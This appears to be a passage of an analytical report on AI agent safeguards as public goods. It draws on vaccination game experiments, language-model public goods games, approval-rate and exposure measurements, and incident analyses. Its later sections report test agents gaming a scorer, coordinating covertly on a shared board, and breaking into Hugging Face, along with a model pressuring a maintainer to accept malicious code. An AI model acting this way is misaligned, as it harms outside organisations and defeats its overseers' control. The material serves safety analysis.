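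Korn (2019), in *Vaccination as social interaction*, found a similar response among 96 people who had just played 20 rounds of I-Vax. Korn asked them to imagine a group of newcomers joining theirs. Players were less willing to vaccinate when the newcomers' vaccination rate was higher, especially in groups that had vaccinated more in the past.

Targeted advice can have the same effect. *Health Games* (Böhm, Betsch and colleagues, 2026), a report on nearly a decade of these experiments, describes how recommending a vaccine to people at high risk made everyone else less willing to get it. If the town's business association recommended filters to firms that hold medical or tax records, the joiner might conclude he didn't need one.

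In all of these games, vaccination is a strategic substitute, like Safeguard B. The games therefore don't show whether firms would remain without Safeguard A even though each would buy it if the others did.

### Telling people that others benefit

Explaining herd immunity did not make people less willing to vaccinate in Betsch and colleagues' experiment, even though it tells them that they can rely on others. Some participants first read a short explanation or used an interactive simulation of an outbreak. For the less contagious disease, average willingness was 59 among these participants and 53 among those who had no explanation. The gain came from the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, where willingness was 57 with an explanation and 45 without. In South Korea, Vietnam and Hong Kong, it was 61 either way.

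At 62% coverage, where a person gains by free riding, a text that stressed how others' vaccinations protect the reader raised willingness to get vaccinated by about 1 point, while a text that stressed how the reader could protect others raised it by about 7. At 42% coverage, the text about the reader's own protection worked better. The simulation raised willingness by at least 6 points regardless of message or coverage, perhaps because people spent about two minutes on it and only 30 seconds on the text.

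These gains are larger than usual. Böhm and colleagues report an unpublished analysis of 43 studies with more than 100,000 participants, in which telling people about community protection raised willingness to vaccinate by 0.12 standard deviations. Interactive methods raised it by 0.29. On the scale that Betsch and colleagues used, these effects would be about 3.5 and 8.5 points. A leaflet about protecting the neighbours would probably persuade few more people to buy filters.

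People also care whom they protect. In *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues ran an I-Vax experiment with 297 players. The odds of vaccinating were 2.4 times as high when the people who would benefit bore little responsibility for being unvaccinated as when they were unwilling to vaccinate. If half the players vaccinated in the second case, about 70% would do so in the first. The bookkeeper might similarly buy a filter to protect clients who can't protect themselves, but be less inclined to buy one to protect a joiner who won't pay for his own.

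Players who contribute to shared protection may also penalize those who don't. In three experiments with 1,032 participants, Korn found that vaccinated players became less generous towards unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated players also became less generous towards other unvaccinated players, but to a lesser degree. Korn concludes that people treat vaccination as a social contract. A similar reaction to firms without a safeguard could give them another reason to adopt it, if others can see whether they have it.

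However, surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, summarised by Böhm and colleagues, found that people were less likely to take precautions they saw mainly as protecting others. These surveys can't establish the cause, but they are discouraging for safeguards like a check on outgoing mail, which doesn't benefit the firm that pays for it.

In an experiment with 288 players, Korn gave some groups a symbolic reward, a coloured star, whenever they eliminated the disease. Players in these groups vaccinated more, but the effect weakened over 20 rounds. Showing a group how another group was doing had no clear effect. Among other I-Vax players, support for compulsory vaccination rose when voluntary coverage fell, but it tended to drop among those who suffered side effects under a compulsory rule.

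### Language models in a public goods game

An AI agent that manages a firm's software could decide whether to renew the filter. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models behave when contributing helps the group but costs the contributor.

Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed. Each agent also chose whether to join a group with sanctions, where members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything,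 and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
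| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less than the other models. The o1-mini agents' contributions eventually fell to zero, and their explanations often cited their own payoff or the Nash equilibrium. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

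The second part of that conclusion is doubtful. The o3-mini agents contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, although more of them free rode at the highest setting. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. To save money, the researchers ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each.

The results for punishment are also hard to interpret, because agents chose whether to join the group with sanctions and how to use them, and nobody ran the same game without punishment. But punishment clearly reduced earnings. At their average contribution, the o3-mini agents on high effort would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing. The GPT-4o agents never punished and earned 48, the most of any model.

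All these models are now old. The prompts also didn't give the agents a goal, though a firm normally would. An instruction to keep software costs down might make even a cooperative model cancel the filter.

### Refusing to trade with those who don't share

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, used a much newer model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, to study whether agents can make each other behave well. In his farming game, each agent grows either barley or hops and must trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer. It then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Agents that invest more are more likely to take over farms that become vacant. Each new farm inherits the winning farm's constitution, a short list of written principles that guides the agent's decisions.

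Generosity to humans therefore slows a farm's growth and makes its principles less likely to spread. This is a harsher test than an ordinary public goods game, where contributions benefit the contributors as a group, because the farms get nothing back even if all of them share.

Chassang compared four constitutions:

- Altruists give at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Enforcers also refuse partners that don't commit to giving at least 40%.
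- Norm enforcers also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers apply all these restrictions only if farms gave more than 40% on average in the previous round. Otherwise they accept any partner that gives something. They also give less themselves, 30% instead of 50%, when their partner doesn't commit to sharing.

Each simulation ran for 100 rounds and began with 100 farms that had the same constitution. In every round, 40 farms changed hands and the agents revised their constitutions based on experience. The software also gave each farm a 25% chance of having one of its principles rewritten from scratch. Chassang ran ten simulations for each starting constitution.

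| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined quickly among the altruists. It lasted longer among the enforcers and longer still among the norm enforcers, but then collapsed in both. In the last 20 rounds, all three populations gave away only about 6% of their beer. The norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than the enforcers did, but hardly more beer, because they refused so many productive trades. The pragmatic population shared more than the others throughout, though its sharing also declined.

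Chassang explains these results with a simpler mathematical model. Altruists do worse than selfish farms because a selfish farm can trade with them and keep all its beer. Enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, but they don't penalise farms that share with humans and trade with everybody. Once such farms are common, selfish farms can find trading partners again. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing to trade with any farm less strict than they are, so a population made up entirely of norm enforcers can repel a few invaders.

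A larger invasion succeeds. Let *u* be the share of farms that are selfish and *s* the share of beer that norm enforcers give away. Since the two types don't trade with each other, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. A norm enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests only 1 − *s* of its beer. Selfish farms therefore grow faster when

*u* > (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

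If norm enforcers give away half, they start winning only once they make up more than two thirds of the population, and selfish farms win once they exceed one third. Random changes in the constitutions can push the population past this tipping point in either direction, but more easily toward selfishness. When such changes are very rare, a population of 11 farms would consist entirely of norm enforcers less than 0.1% of the time.

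Pragmatic norm enforcers avoid falling behind other types while they are outnumbered. In the mathematical version, they keep all their beer and trade with anyone until they are the majority. They then exclude other types, but start sharing only once they are common enough to do so without falling behind. If they eventually give away half their beer, they wait to share until they make up at least two thirds of the farms. When changes are very rare, the population then spends at least half its time in the state where everyone shares.

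The same logic could apply in the town. If only three firms had filters, a wholesaler who refused mail from unfiltered agents would lose most of his customers. If 18 of the 21 had them, refusing would hurt him little but hurt the other three firms a great deal. Such refusals could even fix the free riding with Safeguard B, since firms would need that filter to deal with their neighbours.

This kind of enforcement depends on participants knowing who complies. In the game, farms read each other's constitutions before they trade, but the wholesaler can't inspect the joiner's filter settings, and the joiner could lie about them. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes details of Claude's constitution, but an outsider would struggle to check that it governs every decision. He suggests that agents could judge each other by past choices instead. Exclusion also requires that farms need each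 other, since a few large producers that made their own barley and hops could ignore a boycott.

Some of the decline in sharing is built into the simulation. If the random rewriting picks among all ten possible principles, a given principle has a 92% chance of being overwritten at least once in 100 rounds, even if following it has no disadvantage. Chassang set the rates of rewriting and turnover high to save money on the simulations. The ranking of the four constitutions is therefore more informative than how long any of them lasted, though the ranking is also uncertain because each constitution had only ten runs. Humans received more beer in total under the pragmatic constitution than under the two other kinds of enforcement, but the difference is only borderline significant.

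### What the games leave out

The stakes in these games are tiny. In the one-round version of I-Vax, 100 points are worth $0.20, so the expected cost of the vaccine is about three cents. People who give up that much to protect strangers might not give up $300.

The designers also have to make free riding tempting to study it, so their invented vaccines cause side effects 30% or 45% of the time. These experiments can show how people respond to the temptation, but not how often real safeguards create it. For example, people have little reason to free ride when a $20 filter prevents a $1,000 loss.

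Players also receive far more information than the firms in the town would have. Betsch and colleagues told participants the vaccination rate and the risk of infection. The bookkeeper does not know how many of her correspondents filter their mail or how likely a planted instruction is to reach her. She may go without a filter because she has never heard of prompt injection, in which case the game's incentives would explain little about her decision.

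More realistic experiments are possible. In *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild*, 494 students at a Danish university played I-Vax on phones they carried around. The simulated disease spread between players who came physically close, and players could vaccinate at any time. Researchers could similarly send harmless test instructions through the email agents that firms already use, and offer those firms a filter at different prices.

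Even then, the firms would know that they had a choice. Outside an experiment, the bookkeeper may assume that her agent scans mail from regular correspondents when it doesn't, and many firms will keep the default settings. Neither case is free riding, and an appeal to protect the neighbours would have little effect on a firm that thinks it is already protected.

The farming game comes closest to this situation. As its agents revised their constitutions, they made their commitment to humans weaker or more conditional, or replaced it with notes about growth and seed yields. They seldom dropped it all at once. An email agent that edits its own standing instructions could lose a warning about suspicious messages in the same way, and its owner would find out only by checking.

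## Measurements of how users and operators protect AI systems

With an R0 of 3, a filter that stops 80% of harmful messages would have to cover 83% of firms to end the spread. Checking whether real firms meet a threshold like this requires a count of how many have the safeguard, and there seems to be no such count for email agents. The closest measurements are of coding agents, of programs left open to the internet, and of the general security habits of British businesses.

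### Whether people read what they approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked most users for approval by default before it ran a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests. But a programmer may also reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

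A better test is to insert a dangerous request and record whether users reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. Their rejection rate was highest early in a session, at about 17%, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

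The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product change to defend. However, its data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, which may explain part of the difference. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the automatic check missed 17%.

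Suppose every firm in the town required a person to approve outgoing mail, and staff caught malicious messages as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands. Coverage would be 100%, but with an R0 of 3, each compromised agent would still compromise an average of 2.6 others. The town would look fully protected in a survey that measured only whether firms have an approval step.

### Users who stop approving

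A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The coverage of manual approval is therefore 75% when measured by sessions that start with the checks on, and 38% when measured by users who have never done either.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let an AI agent act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does before stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

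Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. Users who let an agent run can still watch it and stop it when something looks wrong, and they may notice more than someone who clicks through forty requests. Interruptions are less likely when users approve every step, because the agent is already waiting for them. Anthropic interprets the data this way, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

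In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to add technical context or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but not that they would have recognised an attack.

Watching an agent also works better when it writes code than when it sends email. A programmer can test the agent's code and often undo it, but the dental receptionist can't recall a patient's records once the agent has sent them. If she stops approving messages and checks the sent folder instead, she loses more protection than a programmer would by making a similar switch.

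Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because a Claude model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

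The 80% is also a share of actions, and the share of operators could be very different. If the wholesaler's protected agent took 80 actions and 20 other firms' unprotected agents took one each, 80% of the town's actions would come from a protected agent, but only about 5% of the firms would have one.

### Agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw is an agent that its owner manages through a control panel. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), this panel is reachable from the public internet unless the owner restricts access. Security companies scan the internet for exposed panels and have published very different totals.

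Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted exposed installations, while *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted only those with one particular flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 from a scan by SecurityScorecard, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a much higher number from the same scan. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives the largest total, which is taken from another source.

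| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | Exposed | Over 21,000 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | February 3 | Exposed, with one known flaw | Over 17,500 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Exposed | 40,214, later over 135,000 |
| *ASTELD* | August | Reported as facing the internet | Over 500,000 |

Some of the increase is probably real, since OpenClaw was spreading quickly. The share of vulnerable installations is just as unclear. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could fully control 12,812 installations in the same scan, which is 32% of the 40,214. *ASTELD* reports just over 15,000 that attackers could directly exploit, or about 3% of 500,000, although the two numbers may come from different scans. The companies that ran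 the scans sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results.

A scan also misses every installation whose owner kept the panel private, so it can't show what share of operators left theirs open. If 40,000 panels are open, that share is 80% if there are 50,000 installations and 1% if there are four million. The scan also can't show whether an owner filters incoming mail or limits what the agent may do, precautions that matter more against planted instructions.

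### Updates and add-ons

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, or about six a day. If each advisory came with a fix, a non-specialist who updated every two weeks would be missing about 43 fixes on average and about 87 just before each update. Most of these fixes might not matter to that user, but he would struggle to tell which ones did.

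Many operators seem to be further behind than this. SiliconANGLE reports that a large proportion of the exposed installations in SecurityScorecard's scan ran outdated versions although patches were available. A single scan can't measure how long operators take to update, which would require scanning the same installations repeatedly after each fix.

Most of the known problems are ordinary security flaws. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of reported OpenClaw failures, found that access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, more than any other category. Only one of the 470 advisories concerned communication between agents, and 11 concerned the text that the agent's model works from. Attacks using planted instructions may be more common than these counts suggest, because they exploit the way a model reads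 text and can succeed without any programming error for an advisory to describe.

Operators also extend their agents with add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can upload a skill to OpenClaw's marketplace, and an agent can install skills by itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) explains. SANS Internet Storm Center lists an audit by the security company Koi that found 341 malicious skills. Judging the danger would also require knowing how many skills the marketplace offered and how often people installed the malicious ones.

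A malicious skill can also reach every firm in the town directly from the marketplace, without spreading between their agents. If the bookkeeper decides not to install it, the joinery is still exposed, but removing the skill from the marketplace protects both firms.

### What British businesses report

The best official figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the British government's technology department. The research company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 2,112 businesses for DSIT between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted some AI tools, and another 10% were adopting AI or actively considering it.

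Within this combined group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The survey therefore doesn't directly give coverage among businesses that already use AI, but it can be at most about 35%. The combined group makes up 31% of all businesses, so businesses with AI security practices make up 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses. If all of these already used AI, they would be 35% of the businesses that do.

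At most about a third of British businesses using AI had any security practice for it in late 2025, allowing for sampling error. A "practice" could be a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot. The survey also ended before OpenClaw became popular and Muse, dots and Duet came out, so the figure is weak evidence of how many firms filter the mail that an agent reads. It suggests that most firms either don't think about AI security until after they have started using AI or leave it to their suppliers.

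Many businesses also lack ordinary security precautions. Only 34% had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days, compared with 73% of large businesses, and businesses don't always follow their policies. Forty-seven percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

The survey also helps explain why a small firm might not buy a safeguard. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and for three quarters of them it was no more than £200. For the worst-hit 5%, it was at least £4,000. These are the firms' own estimates, and they mostly concern phishing messages sent to people. But a joiner who judges by the typical case will see a $300 filter as poor value, even if nobody else in town has one. The figures also exclude any costs to customers that the firm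 didn't have to pay.

### The missing denominator

Incident counts can seem like a way round the lack of coverage data. If reports of compromised agents double, safeguards must be failing. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of AI × harm per use × share of harms reported

The number of reports will double if twice as many firms use agents or if journalists become twice as interested, even if each agent is as safe as before.

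*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely published incidents track actual ones. It used self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles driven. The study compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories. The monthly numbers from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When the study used each source to sort months into six phases, from no known incidents to a persistent problem, the two agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

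The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly level, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the count did not fall because driving increased, although the drop in the rate was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody records how often people use tools for making deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video), so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub.

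Rough estimates can still be useful. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew by about two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the rate of these bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that the rate really fell while use grew.

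They couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Planted instructions present the same difficulty. If the bookkeeper's filter works, she may never know that anyone attacked her. Even the number of businesses using AI is hard to establish, and the ONS, the British statistics office, calls measuring this "an evolving area".

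To judge whether a safeguard works, one also needs its coverage. Suppose 28 firms in a region report a compromised agent, and 18 of them had a filter. It looks as if filters don't help, but if nearly every firm has one, even a good filter will leave many victims who had it. If *v* is the share of firms with a filter, its efficacy is

*E* = 1 − (18/10)·(1 − *v*)/*v*

| Share of all firms with a filter | Efficacy implied by the same 28 reports |
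|---|---|
| 60% | −20% (firms with a filter fare worse) |
| 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% |

The same reports could come from a useless filter or an excellent one. The formula also assumes that firms with and without filters face equal danger and are equally likely to report a problem. It leaves out any benefit that one firm's filter has for other firms. If the filters reduce the malicious mail that reaches everyone, both groups gain, and comparing them shows only the extra protection a filter gives its owner.

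### Linking one firm's protection to another's safety

None of these measurements shows whether one operator's safeguard protects another operator. Scans describe each installation separately. DSIT asked businesses about their own defences and breaches, but didn't link their answers to the defences of the firms they deal with. It found that only 15% of businesses, and 12% of those with fewer than ten staff, formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. Few businesses would therefore know whether the firms they deal with are protected.

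Matching firms with their correspondents wouldn't be enough to show that one firm's safeguards protect another, because careful firms may prefer to deal with other careful firms. A firm with well-protected correspondents might have fewer breaches because of its own habits. A developer that supplies agents to many small firms could avoid this problem when it introduces a new filter. It could divide its customers into groups that mostly write to each other and randomly vary the share of firms covered in each group, as in the proposed laboratory test for herd immunity. It could then compare breaches across groups among the firms still waiting for the filter.

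Coverage is easier to measure for safeguards that the developer switches on for everyone. The developer knows how many customers have the filter and how many have turned it off, and could publish both numbers. Coverage is hardest to measure among firms that run OpenClaw themselves, because they don't report their settings to anyone.

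## Incident reports and who bore the harm

An incident report can show whose safeguard failed and who was harmed, whereas scans and surveys describe each firm separately. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show both, though none involves small firms exchanging email.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

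The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to retrieve a secret string from a program by using one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be beaten in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

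Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The published version of ExploitGym includes such a check, but OpenAI's version didn't. The attack therefore gained the agents nothing, since they could have submitted their answers without it.

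OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also broke into one other service. OpenAI's customers lost no data and its products kept working. The harm was a clear externality because it fell on organisations other than the one running the agents.

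### Whose safeguards failed

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, provided the agents can't get out. METR thinks the missing classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it didn't investigate this. OpenAI likewise says the checks it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. So OpenAI had a suitable safeguard in place for its customers but not for the test agents, which posed more danger to outsiders.

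OpenAI also had several warnings. According to its report, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet around May 26. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity crashed the software-installation system, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents had a new message board the next day. The people in charge of incident response hadn't understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

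Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the attack on July 20.

Other parties' precautions fell short too. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's servers, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed online. One agent found 14 of these in a public dataset. The exposed credentials resemble a weakest-link problem, because even if 13 of the 14 users had cancelled theirs, the last one might still have let the agents in.

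Better containment at OpenAI alone would probably have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, and wider adoption by other AI companies would have made no difference. Hugging Face was like the airline that loads another carrier's bag. It could strengthen its own checks, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. This kind of harm calls for pressure on one organisation rather than a threshold of adoption across the industry.

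OpenAI contributed to a public good on July 6 by telling JFrog, the maker of the software-installation system, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had used to take control. Anyone else who runs that software can benefit from a fix. The disclosure didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents got out through a different flaw two days later.

The account of what went wrong inside OpenAI depends largely on OpenAI, which set the dates for METR's investigation. The two organisations agreed on questions that left out the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the break-in and OpenAI's response. METR's evidence is much stronger on what the agents did and said to each other, but its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR found errors in the model's analysis and can't rule out that the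 model was misleading on purpose.

### Agents that contributed to a public good

The agents on the board were good at a kind of cooperation that economists worry will fail. A general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them, but finding one required experiments that could ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. Many agents volunteered, and others looked for agents to recruit that had little budget left and might be willing to sacrifice their own task. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

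In the public goods games described earlier, success meant contributing rather than free riding. Here the contributions benefited the group at the expense of Hugging Face. A developer that trains its agents to be more cooperative may therefore make them more dangerous to outsiders, unless the training also covers whom to cooperate with and on what. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training in cooperation played an important part. OpenAI had taught agents to work under the direction of other agents, which may have made them more willing to accept assignments from the board.

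### Contagion or a shared cause

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) infer that the behaviour spread from agent to agent through messages, and they compare this to a disease spreading through contact.

Most of their paper consists of proofs about the limits of checking agents in advance. One proof uses two agents that are safe alone but not together. The first only ever sends a number, and the second does something dangerous only if it receives that number. Franco and Gershenson see the message board as the same situation on a much larger scale. They suggest asking whether a dangerous behaviour, once it appears, dies out or reaches most of a system, which is essentially what R0 measures. They also warn against relying on this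 measure for long, since it would probably favour agents that are better at hiding their intentions.

They make the comparison in one paragraph of their conclusions and don't fit a model of spread to the data. The transcripts provide some support for it. Anderson cites an agent that gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. METR found that 25 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were acting on a direct assignment from another agent.

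But the 90% figure describes an unusual group. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" can mean, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Most of the others never saw the board, so nobody knows how they would have responded. The agents that saw it may have been much more susceptible than average.

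Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, offers a different explanation, in which the agents responded separately to the same news, much as people on a street open umbrellas when it starts to rain without copying one another. The news was a series of discoveries posted on the board. On July 11, for example, one agent announced a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day.

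Graber's model starts from an agent that already has the right answer but doesn't know whether the scorer will check how it got it. Let *π* be the agent's confidence that the scorer checks. If there is no check, the agent will pass anyway, and an attack can only get it shut down. If there is a check, the agent will fail unless somebody finds a way to alter the record. Attacking is worthwhile when

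*π*·(*ψ* + *k*) > (1 − *π*)·*η*

where *ψ* is the rate at which an attacker can fix its own record, *k* reflects how much it values helping the others fix theirs, and *η* is the perceived risk of being shut down. (Graber breaks *k* down further, into the size of the group and how fast attackers find a general method.) The agent's confidence therefore has to exceed

*π*\*\* = *η*/(*η* + *ψ* + *k*)

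If *η* is 0.3 and *ψ* + *k* is 0.2, only agents that are more than 60% confident will attack. If a discovery then raises *ψ* + *k* to 0.7, the threshold falls to 30%, and every agent whose confidence lies between 30% and 60% now has a reason to join. They all join at about the same time, which looks just like contagion from outside, even though none of them is copying another.

In the first version of the model, each additional attacker gives the others a reason to wait, because attackers may find a method that works for everybody and an agent can let them take the risk. Attacking is then a strategic substitute, like vaccination, and free riding limits the harm. But this version fits the record poorly. It can't reproduce the roughly thirty hours in which only a stable minority attacked, and it gets the mix of attackers wrong. In Graber's final account, agents hold different beliefs about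 the scorer and react to a sequence of discoveries, and the pattern of participation doesn't depend on agents influencing each other's decisions. The evidence that public discoveries triggered the attacks is therefore better than the evidence that attackers encouraged others to wait.

Even the final account explains only part of the episode. About a dozen agents made the discoveries, often by directing others, and Graber takes the timing of those discoveries as given. Graber also proposes a test that could count against the theory, which is to check whether, among agents that arrived at the same hour with the same budget left, those with an assignment from a coordinator attacked sooner. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had assignments that traced back to one leading coordinator, but the published data don't identify them. The paper is a preprint written with substantial help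 from language models, and Graber invites readers to rerun the code instead of trusting the numbers.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Agents clearly passed information to each other, since the discoveries were public only because agents kept posting them. It is still uncertain whether reading the board made agents more willing to attack or just showed willing agents how.

How willingness spreads affects which safeguards would work. If it spreads along chains of contacts, making some agents resistant protects others further down the chain. On a board that everyone reads, each agent sees the message directly, so one agent's resistance doesn't protect another. Making 90% of the 533 agents immune would have left about 53 as exposed as before, and 53 agents sharing their results might have been enough to do serious damage. Making the dozen discoverers immune, or removing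 the board, would have been more useful.

Graber also recommends keeping the record where agents can't reach it. Both *ψ* and *k* are then zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so no agent attacks unless it is certain that the scorer checks. OpenAI could do this alone, but it would have to make sure the agents knew. Agents that wrongly believed they could alter the record would still have a reason to try, and these agents were already wrong about the scorer.

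The same confusion could arise in the town. Suppose all 21 firms run the same model and their agents all visit the same supplier's web page, where someone has planted an instruction. That instruction could compromise all 21 in one afternoon, even if no emails passed between them. Anderson distinguishes this from spread between agents, and warns that one bad feature in a shared environment can make many copies of a model fail together. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know which firm's agent failed first and what it then sent to the others.

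### A maintainer's refusal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in July 2026. During its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressured its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code.

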